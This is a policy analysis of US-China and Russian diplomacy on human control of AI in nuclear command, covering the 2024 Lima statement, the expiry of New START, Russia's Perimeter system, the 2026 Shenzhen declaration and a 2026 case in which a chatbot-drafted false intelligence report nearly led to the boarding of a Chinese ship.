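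The presidents agreed to talk but announced no ban. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), they "affirmed the need to convene" government experts to address the risks of advanced AI systems. The American account of this agreement did not mention weapons.

A ban on AI in drones was never very plausible. Less than three months earlier, the Pentagon had announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's advantage in numbers. The nuclear part of the report may have had a stronger basis, since the two presidents agreed on something like it a year later. But when reporters in Lima asked whether China's position had changed, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said of the 2023 meeting, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement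 today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

On November 6, 2023, State Department and Chinese foreign ministry officials met in Washington for the two countries' first arms control talks in almost five years. The American officials asked China to be more open about its nuclear buildup and suggested practical steps to reduce risk. They later complained that Beijing had not given a substantive answer. By the end of that year, the governments had one set of talks on AI and another on nuclear arms, and AI in nuclear command could have come up in either.

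### Geneva, May 2024

The AI experts met once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the US delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. According to the White House, the Chinese delegation included officials from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The White House listed no one from either country's defense ministry.

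The Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", but didn't publicly explain what they meant. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had taken a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, link this complaint to US export controls on advanced chips and an order by Biden restricting American investment in Chinese AI. Beijing also wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI, which they note could sideline the United States. Both governments still called the discussion constructive.

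Each side had reasons to find the other's agenda unwelcome. It was awkward for China to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while the United States was trying to keep it from buying the chips that advanced AI needs. The United States saw export controls as a matter of national security, not something to trade for progress on safety. Sullivan reaffirmed this position in Lima, saying that controls on high-end chips would stay and that the administration would urge its successor to keep them.

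Neither the American statement nor the parts of the Chinese one that Keaten and Chan quote mentions nuclear weapons, but American officials were pursuing the subject in public. On May 2, Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the State Department, had invited China and Russia to match the promise the three Western powers made in 2022. A China-US Focus commentary on the Geneva meeting suggested that later rounds might include defense departments and that the two countries could take up AI in their talks on arms control and risk reduction. RSIS (2024), however, warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the AI talks.

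The two governments held no second round while Biden was in office, although in August they spoke of arranging one. The arms-control channel closed two months after the Geneva talks.

### China suspends the arms-control talks

On July 17, 2024, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that China had put off discussing a new round of talks on arms control and non-proliferation. He blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which he said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", and said Washington would have to respect China's core interests if it wanted the talks to continue. In June the State Department had approved one such sale, worth about $360 million, of more than a thousand attack drones that circle over an area before diving on a target.

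The State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other parts of the relationship were in trouble. It argued that competition made such talks more necessary.

The American argument is the usual one for arms control between rivals, and it has a precedent in the missile limits that Washington and Moscow negotiated during the Vietnam War. But those two countries had forces of similar size. China had far fewer warheads, believed that the talks mostly served an American wish to learn about its arsenal, and had little to lose by cancelling them in protest over Taiwan.

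The suspension also shows how vulnerable any US–China arrangement on AI and nuclear weapons is to disputes over other issues. Nobody had accused the arms-control negotiators of bad faith on nuclear matters, and the talks had produced no commitments for either side to break.

### The statement in Lima

Biden and Xi last met as presidents on November 16, 2024, in Xi's hotel in Lima, alongside a Pacific economic summit. They signed no joint document. Each government published its own account, known as a readout, and the agreement consists of what the two readouts have in common.

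The American account of the meeting is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The fullest Chinese account in English is *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on the website of China's Ministry of Commerce.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders affirmed a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | They "stressed" the same need, in the same words |
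| Military AI | They stressed the need to weigh the risks and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned |
| AI risks and safety | They affirmed the need to address the risks and improve safety | Not mentioned |
| Cooperation on AI | They affirmed international cooperation and AI for good | The same |

The nuclear sentence is almost identical in the two accounts, so officials must have settled it before the meeting. China's account leaves out the line on military AI, though that line's wording is close to that of a Chinese initiative on AI governance from October 2023, which called on major powers to take a "prudent and responsible" attitude to AI in the military field. China could hardly have objected to the language. It may have left the line out to keep the emphasis on cooperation, or because it did not want to record a bilateral commitment about its conventional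 forces. The two accounts also share a general line about cooperation on AI, but the nuclear sentence is the only statement about weapons that is safe to call an agreement.

Neither full readout mentions AI in the sentence on nuclear weapons, although both place that sentence directly after sentences about AI. A shorter official report, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), made the connection explicit by referring to human control "instead of AI". The grammar of the Chinese-language original, by the Xinhua reporters Han and Yang, is slightly ambiguous. It could mean either that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons or that the two countries should uphold a decision that people control their use. Xinhua's English follows the first reading. The second would be somewhat broader, because "use" could include what happens after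 the order is given.

According to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had never made this statement before.

### What "the decision to use nuclear weapons" leaves out

The phrase clearly covers a leader's decision to fire. A system that detected an attack and launched missiles in return without a human decision would violate it. On any natural reading, so would giving software the authority to fire if it lost contact with the leadership.

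A harder case would be a government that decided in peacetime that its missiles should launch automatically if nuclear explosions destroyed the capital. A person would have made that decision, just as a Harpy's crew decides to launch it without knowing which radar it will hit, so the government could claim that a human had controlled the decision in advance. Most people would think this defeated the purpose of the promise, but the Lima sentence does not specify when the person must decide or how much they must know about the attack.

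The 2024 statement does not cover most of what comes before the decision to use nuclear weapons, from the satellite warning to the list of options. Software could also match warheads to silos, airfields and command posts, and recommend which package of targets to strike. A leader who accepted the recommendation would still have made the decision.

The statement does not cover delivery systems either. Once a leader has ordered an attack, a nuclear-armed missile or underwater drone could choose its own route, evade defenses and perhaps switch to another target if the first was gone. The statement also does not cover preparations short of use, which matter a good deal for China because it stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles. If software advised Chinese commanders to bring the two together and disperse the launchers, American satellites might detect the movement and American officers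 might interpret it as preparation to attack. The use of software on both sides could therefore bring the two presidents closer to a decision on nuclear use without either of them breaking the commitment made in Lima.

The statement also does not protect the systems that leaders would rely on. Either country could use AI to find the other's missile submarines, break into its warning networks or forge a message from its commanders, and still truthfully say that people controlled all of its own nuclear decisions.

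### Why China had hesitated

Two months before Lima, China had declined to sign the Seoul summit's declaration, which repeated the 2022 pledge. When a reporter in Lima asked how Beijing's position had changed since then, Sullivan said he could not speak for China's decision-making. Chinese officials have not explained the change in any detail, so their reasons have to be inferred from China's other statements and actions at the time.

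One explanation is that Beijing thought the United States had the wrong priority. For decades China has argued that the main nuclear danger comes from countries willing to use the weapons first, and in July 2024 it proposed that the five recognized nuclear powers negotiate a treaty against doing so. The United States has never adopted a no-first-use policy. From Beijing's point of view, a pledge about human control let Washington look responsible while keeping the option to strike first.

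China also relies on secrecy to protect a smaller force. A promise about "all actions critical to informing" a decision raises more questions than a promise about the decision alone, including which actions those are and how China's new early-warning system handles them. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that the Lima agreement came after China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months.

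The 2022 paper containing the sentence on human control condemns Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" in its opening paragraph. Other governments could adopt that sentence without the rest, as the Seoul summit did, but Chinese diplomats would have known that three Western powers wrote it and were asking China to make a commitment they had already made.

The Lima wording removed most of these difficulties. It was shorter, it did not cover the warning system, and Xi could present it as something two equal powers had affirmed together. Xi may also have wanted to leave something constructive on the record before Trump returned to office, though this is a guess. He spent much of the meeting warning Biden about Taiwan and objecting to American technology controls.

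### A first step or a free promise

Sullivan presented the statement as a foundation. He told reporters that "you need to start somewhere" and that human control of nuclear decisions was a good place to start. When a reporter asked about an imminent threat, he said he did not believe there was one. He described a longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" about either subject.

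Sceptics can accept all of that and still conclude that neither government gave anything up by making the promise. Neither had announced any plan to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. American policy already forbade it, and GZERO Media points out that Biden had issued a memorandum on the subject only a month earlier. The Chinese Communist Party does not trust its own generals to act without orders, so it was unlikely to leave the decision to a computer. The statement came with no definitions, no date for another meeting and no inspections, so if one side broke the promise, the other would probably never find out.

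Some people have wanted what the promise rules out, however. In 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that shrinking warning times might require an automated response system based on AI. Their proposal was not adopted, and the general who ran the Pentagon's AI center at the time publicly rejected putting AI in charge of nuclear decisions. But a country that fears a sudden strike on its leaders still has a motive to make retaliation automatic, and Chinese strategists have long worried about such a strike. If that fear grows, a promise that required no sacrifice in 2024 could become a major concession, so it is easier to obtain before then.

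The Lima statement added almost nothing to US commitments, since the United States had already promised more in 2022. But it was China's first such promise about nuclear weapons, and it was made in Xi's own name. In the Chinese system, that gives some protection to officials who want to discuss the subject. A diplomat or scholar who raised human control in nuclear command could now quote the president, whereas before November 2024 he might have seemed to be repeating an American demand.

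Some evidence suggests that the idea has spread. By July 2026 the Arms Control Association had listed statements in favor of human control by all five recognized nuclear powers and by India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. The Association calls the result "a broad but loose consensus". India's foreign secretary told a disarmament conference in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", which is closer to the wording of the Lima statement than to the 2022 pledge. No evidence shows that the Lima statement caused this, and the short version is also the easiest to say.

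That seems about right for the Lima statement too. Both governments expect that a machine will not give the order to use nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed on how far AI may shape that order. American and Chinese planners are much more likely to be tempted to use AI to shape the order than to give it.

### Statements since 2025

When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that the next administration would keep the agreement, he said, "No, obviously not." The Trump administration kept the principle. In its May 2026 national report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, it said the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association.

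This wording comes from the 2022 posture review, but it omits a qualifier. The Biden text required a human in the loop for all actions "critical to" informing and executing a decision, and the 2026 text drops "critical to." Read strictly, the new version is broader, because the government can no longer exempt actions it considers uncritical. But it could also be read as weaker, requiring only that somebody take part at some point in informing the president, whereas the Biden text required a person for each critical action. The general promise remains, but a month after the report, Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum that had contained the more detailed rule.

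China has come close to repeating the promise. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, it said it was essential that people bear final responsibility and keep every relevant weapons system "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". This covers more weapons than the Lima sentence but does not single out the decision to use nuclear ones. The stated purpose also differs, because an American reader worries that a machine might persuade a president to fire, while "unauthorized actions" suggests a concern about weapons, or perhaps officers, acting without the leadership's permission. A Chinese system that gave Xi bad advice and then waited for his order would meet this standard.

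In a July 2026 review, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for nuclear powers' use of AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear powers about how to put human control into practice. Trump and Xi discussed military AI at their own meetings that year.

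## Russia's arms-control withdrawals and the three-way nuclear question

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in 2024, New START still limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. It expired on February 5, 2026, and no treaty has limited them since. China never belonged to New START, but the end of US–Russian arms control has changed its talks with Washington. The United States now wants China in any successor treaty, and the US Army can base missiles near China that an earlier treaty with Moscow prohibited. In November 2026, Russia joined the United States and China in promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, which Washington had mostly discussed with Moscow and Beijing separately.

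### How the agreements ended

| Agreement | What it covered | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defenses against long-range missiles | US left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | US left in August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Unarmed observation flights over members' territory | US left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
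| Nuclear test ban treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Never in force; Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear forces | Russia suspended it in February 2023; expired in February 2026 |

Russian officials trace the decline of arms control to 2002, when the Bush administration left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build defenses against states such as North Korea and Iran. Moscow feared that the same defenses could one day stop the Russian missiles that survived an American first strike. In *Is There a Future for Arms Control*, Sergey Ryabkov (2026), the deputy foreign minister who handles arms control, called the treaty the "first victim" of an American search for military supremacy. China has the same worry about missile defense, and more reason for it, because its nuclear force is much smaller than Russia's.

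Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing, and later deploying, a cruise missile that flew farther than the treaty allowed. Russia denied this and answered that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. When Trump withdrew from the treaty in 2019, his officials also pointed to China, which was not bound by it and had built large numbers of the missiles it banned. The following year he withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in 2021 after American allies would not promise to keep flight data from Washington. DiNanno (2026), the State Department's current head of arms control, defends both American withdrawals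 and, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, blamed Russian violations for an "intolerable disadvantage".

After the INF treaty ended, Russia said it would not deploy the formerly banned missiles in any region until the United States did. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It dropped the moratorium in August 2025, saying that American missiles were appearing in Europe and Asia. The US Army had sent a launcher that the treaty would have banned to the Philippines in 2024, so one of the deployments Russia cited was aimed mainly at China.

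Putin suspended New START in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia had already refused to readmit American inspectors in August 2022. Putin accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and of seeking Russia's strategic defeat, and said that British and French weapons should be taken into account too. The Biden administration called the suspension legally invalid. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) cites the Biden administration's "extremely hostile policy", American missile defenses and unspecified American breaches as the reasons for the suspension.

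That November Putin also withdrew Russia's ratification of the test ban treaty to mirror the United States, which signed the treaty in 1996 but never ratified it. China has not ratified it either. Russia remains a signatory, and in September 2026 its foreign ministry told the news site Moscow 24 that it still observes the testing moratorium that the Soviet Union declared in 1990. The United States disputes this, and DiNanno said that Russia has conducted small nuclear tests in violation of the moratorium. He also said that China conducted a concealed nuclear test on June 22, 2020, which Beijing denies. In 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to resume testing "on an equal basis".

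New START allowed a single five-year extension, which Biden and Putin used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, he wrote that it was "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated", and that experts should work on a better one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026).

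Russia announced that neither it nor the United States was still bound by New START. A week later its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) also describes reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi discussed a six-month informal understanding. The Kremlin confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not.

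### What the two countries lost

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. Kristensen and Korda estimate that both countries have more than 1,550 deployed warheads, but this does not show cheating, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and excluded shorter-range weapons.

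Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The two countries also exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other when a missile or bomber moved to another base or changed status. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications, or nearly six notifications a day for twelve years.

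Most of New START's verification measures had ended before the treaty expired. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia stopped sending data and most notifications when it suspended the treaty, and the United States withheld its own in response. By February 2026 only the numerical limits remained, and each government had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to check the other's compliance. A 1988 agreement, separate from New START, requires the two countries to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe that agreement.

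The United States and Russia could now quickly deploy more warheads without building new missiles, because many of their missiles carry fewer warheads than they can hold. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators in February that Russia could quickly pull ahead if Washington ignored Putin's offer and began adding warheads. DiNanno listed expanding current forces among the steps now open to Trump, along with new shorter-range nuclear weapons.

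China also loses from the end of New START's limits, although the treaty never restricted its forces. The limits capped the American force that China's weapons have to survive. Analysts commonly assume that an attacker would aim two warheads at each hardened silo. Attacking China's 320 or so new silos would then take about 640 warheads, roughly two-fifths of the 1,550 that the treaty allowed. American planners who also had to cover Russian targets could see this as a reason to deploy more. If they did, Chinese planners would have a stronger reason to fire on warning, before the silos were hit, which would leave only minutes for anyone to examine the warning.

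### Washington, Beijing and Moscow each set a condition

The day before New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was now "impossible" without China because of its large and fast-growing stockpile. Kimball (2026) quoted this in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* as confirmation that Trump would not keep limits with Russia alone. DiNanno also argued this, in more detail. He said New START covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons, only a fraction of Russia's, and "exactly zero" Chinese ones. Russia's share was small, he said, because the treaty excluded thousands of its shorter-range warheads and new systems such as the Poseidon torpedo.

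Trump has been less strict than his officials about including China. In January he told *The New York Times* that Chinese participation would be appropriate but that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". His first administration also insisted on including China in 2020, and got neither a three-way negotiation nor a lasting agreement with Russia.

China's answer has hardly changed since then. In 2020 its arms-control chief said China would gladly join talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. Hours after DiNanno's speech, the Chinese disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" because the two largest nuclear powers had a "special and primary" responsibility to cut first. He also urged Washington to accept Putin's offer.

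This position does not constrain Beijing's buildup, which makes American officials suspicious of it. DiNanno complained that China had used the period of US–Russian restraint to expand its arsenal. But it is also a serious argument. An equal limit at today's American level would allow China to build several times as many warheads as it has, while one at China's level would require the United States to give up more than 80% of its stockpile. Freezing all three stockpiles at their current size would make China's inferiority permanent. Inspections would also disadvantage China more than the others, because it relies on secrecy.

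Russia says that any multilateral negotiation must include Britain and France. Ryabkov called this "imperative" in April and accused Washington of sidestepping it. Britain has roughly 225 warheads and France roughly 290, and both plan to add more. Because both are American allies, Moscow sees little sense in counting China's 620 warheads and ignoring theirs. Britain and France reply that their forces are small and independent of Washington's.

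The three conditions are harder to reconcile than they look, because the governments add up their opponents differently. An American planner who has to deter Russia and China together faces stockpiles of 5,020 warheads with 3,700. A Russian planner who counts the three Western powers together faces about 4,215 with 4,400. Suppose each wanted at least as many as its combined opponents:

United States ≥ Russia + China

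Russia ≥ United States + Britain + France

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

0 ≥ China + Britain + France,

which is possible only if those three countries have no nuclear weapons at all. Neither Washington nor Moscow has formally demanded this kind of equality, and it is not necessary for deterrence. In 2023 Jake Sullivan said that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined. A country needs enough weapons that would survive an attack, which depends more on submarines and mobile launchers than on totals. But any treaty would have to win over legislators and generals in several capitals, and they tend to compare totals.

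In November 2026, Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 of his own. China has not published any such offer. If it is real, Beijing has at least stated a condition for stopping. A cut of that size would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, still almost three times China's present stockpile. Trump called it "a hard thing to do for me", though he also said that a country needs only about ten weapons.

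Russian officials have given conflicting signals about whether they want to talk. In August the newspaper *Kommersant* reported that there was no dialogue with Washington and that Moscow saw no point in making more proposals. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on replacing New START should have begun "yesterday" because they would be slow and technical (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Three weeks later, according to the business daily *Vedomosti*, Ryabkov saw no conditions for resuming the strategic dialogue with Washington.

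### Perimeter

Russia is the only one of the three countries known to have built a system that could launch nuclear missiles after its leaders are dead. The Soviet Union put this system, Perimeter, into service in 1985. Western writers usually call it the Dead Hand. Former Soviet officers describe it as more limited than Western writers often do when they portray a machine that would end the world by itself.

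According to Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Soviet nuclear communications, Perimeter normally lies dormant, and the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Its sensors would then monitor light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected any, the system would check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. Working links would count as evidence that someone with authority was alive. If the links were dead, authority to launch would pass to a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers also considered a version without the crew, but the leadership reportedly rejected it.

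In this account, software establishes the facts and people carry out the launch. It is unclear whether those people make a real decision. They are junior officers underground who have been trained to launch when they lose contact with their superiors and their instruments indicate that the capital has been destroyed, though they might refuse. Perimeter would probably still satisfy the Lima wording about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the leadership must activate it and a crew must fire.

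Yarynich defended Perimeter because he thought it made leaders less hasty. A leader who receives a doubtful warning may fire at once for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. If he trusts Perimeter, he can wait, since Russia will be able to strike back even if the warning was real and he is killed. This is an advantage over launching on warning, but it depends on the leader actually waiting and on sensors that do not mistake an accident combined with a communications failure for an attack. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter American planners who had never heard of it.

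The system still exists. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that it was on combat duty. Little is publicly known about its present form, including whether any of it uses AI, though the 1980s design needed only fixed rules. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, reminded Trump of the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel. Trump replied the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia.

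### What Russia has said about AI in nuclear command

Russia has not matched the promise Britain, France and the United States made in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, although the State Department publicly invited it to in May 2024. A month later, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov was asked about nuclear security in an age of AI competition. He said that work already done on deterrence would keep Russia secure for decades, according to Reuters' *Russia has nuclear advances for an AI era*. His reported answer was about whether Russia's weapons would still get through and did not address who would decide to fire them.

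Russia's fullest official statement concerns military AI in general. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) said that each state should choose its own methods of human control, a position Russia later repeated in Geneva, and added that "direct control should not be the only option". He did not mention nuclear command. But if Russia applied the same rule there, Perimeter would easily comply, since Russia's leaders control it indirectly by deciding when to switch it on. Russia would find it harder to accept the American promise to keep a human in the loop for informing and executing a nuclear decision.

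Some Russian specialists see AI as a way to strengthen deterrence. *Nuclear Weapons*, from PIR Center, a Moscow institute that studies arms control, describes one effect of AI as improving nuclear command and making retaliation "inevitable". Yarynich made the same argument about older technology. This view is not official policy, but it would appeal to any country that feared a strike on its leaders, including China. A bibliography for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, found the Russian debate split between military journals, which deal with early warning and command, and international-relations journals, which deal with arms control. The officers who might one day put AI into the command system therefore seem to write mostly for other officers.

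The Lima wording does not cover self-steering delivery systems such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo meant to cross an ocean. Radio signals hardly reach it at depth, so it presumably has to navigate on its own. Russia has tested it successfully, according to DiNanno. A treaty could ban or limit such torpedoes without mentioning AI.

### Can a promise of human control stand apart from limits?

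A rule that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons does not require equal arsenals, so the differences in arsenal size that block a three-way treaty do not prevent agreement on it. The Lima meeting is good evidence that such a rule is politically possible, because Xi affirmed human control there four months after China suspended arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit long-range missiles.

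Russia is less willing to separate nuclear engagement from wider relations. Ryabkov said in April that engagement among nuclear powers "cannot be separated" from the overall state of their relations, and asked for political groundwork that includes respect for each other's core interests, which in practice means Ukraine and NATO. If the United States and China made their agreement depend on Russia joining, they would take on both this condition and the one about Britain and France.

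A promise that a person will make the decision also does not guarantee how long that person will have, and the lapse of arms-control treaties could shorten that time. A ballistic missile fired from 2,000 kilometers away arrives in less than half the time of one fired from another continent, which would leave Xi half as long to decide even if he kept his promise. The INF treaty kept American and Russian ground-launched missiles of that range out of Europe and Asia for three decades, and DiNanno said that American ones were now "near deployment". Those planned for Asia carry conventional warheads, but a Chinese warning officer could not be sure of that while one was in flight.

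In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews. A notification that reaches the crews can settle such an alarm in seconds. Without one, an officer has to judge from the sensor data alone and is more tempted to rely on software that estimates the probability of an attack.

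The Lima sentence can hold without limits on arsenals. A 2022-style promise covering the information that leads to a decision would be much less useful without such limits, or at least notifications, because the person reviewing a machine's assessment needs time and an independent source to check it against. Notifications are easier to get than limits because they do not require China to accept inferiority or the United States to give up weapons.

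In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced deep cuts in shorter-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. In his speech, DiNanno said that the United States kept its word and that Russia went on to modernize and expand those forces. Russia has said that it carried out its reductions. Three decades later the two governments still disagree about whether Russia kept its promise, even though someone could in principle count the missiles and warheads. A dispute over a promise about how a leader uses software would be harder to settle.

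### The Declaration toward Peace

Trump, Xi and Putin met together for the first time on November 19, 2026, at a villa in Shenzhen during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Accounts of the meeting's length range from 70 to 90 minutes. Their short joint declaration appears in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) and the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Each government listed its own country first in the title. *'Nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, printed the text the same day.

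The declaration opens with the leaders' commitment to "maintaining strategic stability and international security", followed by four numbered points. In the first three, the leaders say they want to reform the United Nations, plan to produce more refined fuel, and hold that the International Criminal Court, which has had an arrest warrant out for Putin since 2023, must not abuse its jurisdiction. The fourth point covers nuclear weapons in two sentences. The leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

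The declaration does not mention AI, autonomous weapons or human control. It gives no date, place or level for the dialogue and contains no promise to limit or cut anything. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the text contains no such pledge. Trump and Xi discussed AI in a separate meeting that day.

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the five recognized nuclear powers repeated it on January 3, 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The 2022 statement went further than the one from Shenzhen. In it, the five powers also said that each intended to strengthen its measures against "unauthorized or unintended use" of nuclear weapons, and they repeated earlier assurances that they were not aiming the weapons at one another. The passage on unintended use is the closest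 that Russia, China and the United States have come to a joint text on control of nuclear weapons. Officials preparing the Shenzhen meeting could easily have repeated it, so either nobody proposed it or one of the three did not want it.

The promise of a dialogue is new. The phrase "reducing nuclear risks" is useful because it is broad enough to cover hotlines, launch notifications and human control without requiring anyone to discuss the number of weapons. Open Magazine's *‘A nuclear war cannot be won’* (2026) contrasts this wording with Trump's remarks at the table about reducing the number of nuclear weapons on Earth. Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, as Chinese leaders do, but Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that he did not repeat that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will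 negotiate. He may have been preparing a change of position, but he may equally have been a polite host, and one speech is not enough to tell.

Most outside reactions were cool. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quoted Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who called the line on nuclear war "positive" but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy". Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London was more struck by the attack on international courts, and thought that Putin had gained credibility and Trump a photograph. Senate Democratic leader Charles Schumer called the summit "a historic embarrassment". Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, contrasted the promise of a dialogue with the 1987 summit, at which Reagan and Gorbachev welcomed an agreement to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction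 Centers in their capitals. Those centers later carried the New START notifications.

The leaders differed in how successful they said the meeting was. Trump rated it 12 on a scale of zero to 10. Xi spoke of seeds that would take root and bear fruit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). Putin called the meeting highly productive but conceded that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

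His own officials soon lowered expectations further. On November 20 Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well, *Kommersant* reported. He said the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer, but thought it would be rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons, which he did not name, were appearing. If he had military AI in mind, Russia might want to discuss it as part of a broad negotiation rather than as a separate promise that the three countries could make quickly. Five days later Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that the foreign ministries would continue the work from Shenzhen and could arrange contacts on nuclear risks among themselves. According to the news site Life.ru, they had not yet scheduled any three-way consultations.

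## The 2026 cargo ship alarm and the evidence on human review

A promise of human control depends on reviewers noticing when a machine's advice is wrong. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had prepared with a chatbot. People caught the mistake, but only after aircraft had taken off.

### What CNN reported

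*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18, made the episode public. An intelligence report that circulated through the military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the military made plans to intercept it. CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said military planes had taken off.

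According to Schuler's (2026) summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the error arose after an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and produced a wrong conclusion about what was on board. The same analyst next had AI rewrite this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports. Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the boarding.

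CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. It is also unclear what made officials look again. How safe the process appears depends on whether it was a required check, an officer's doubts or a lucky question.
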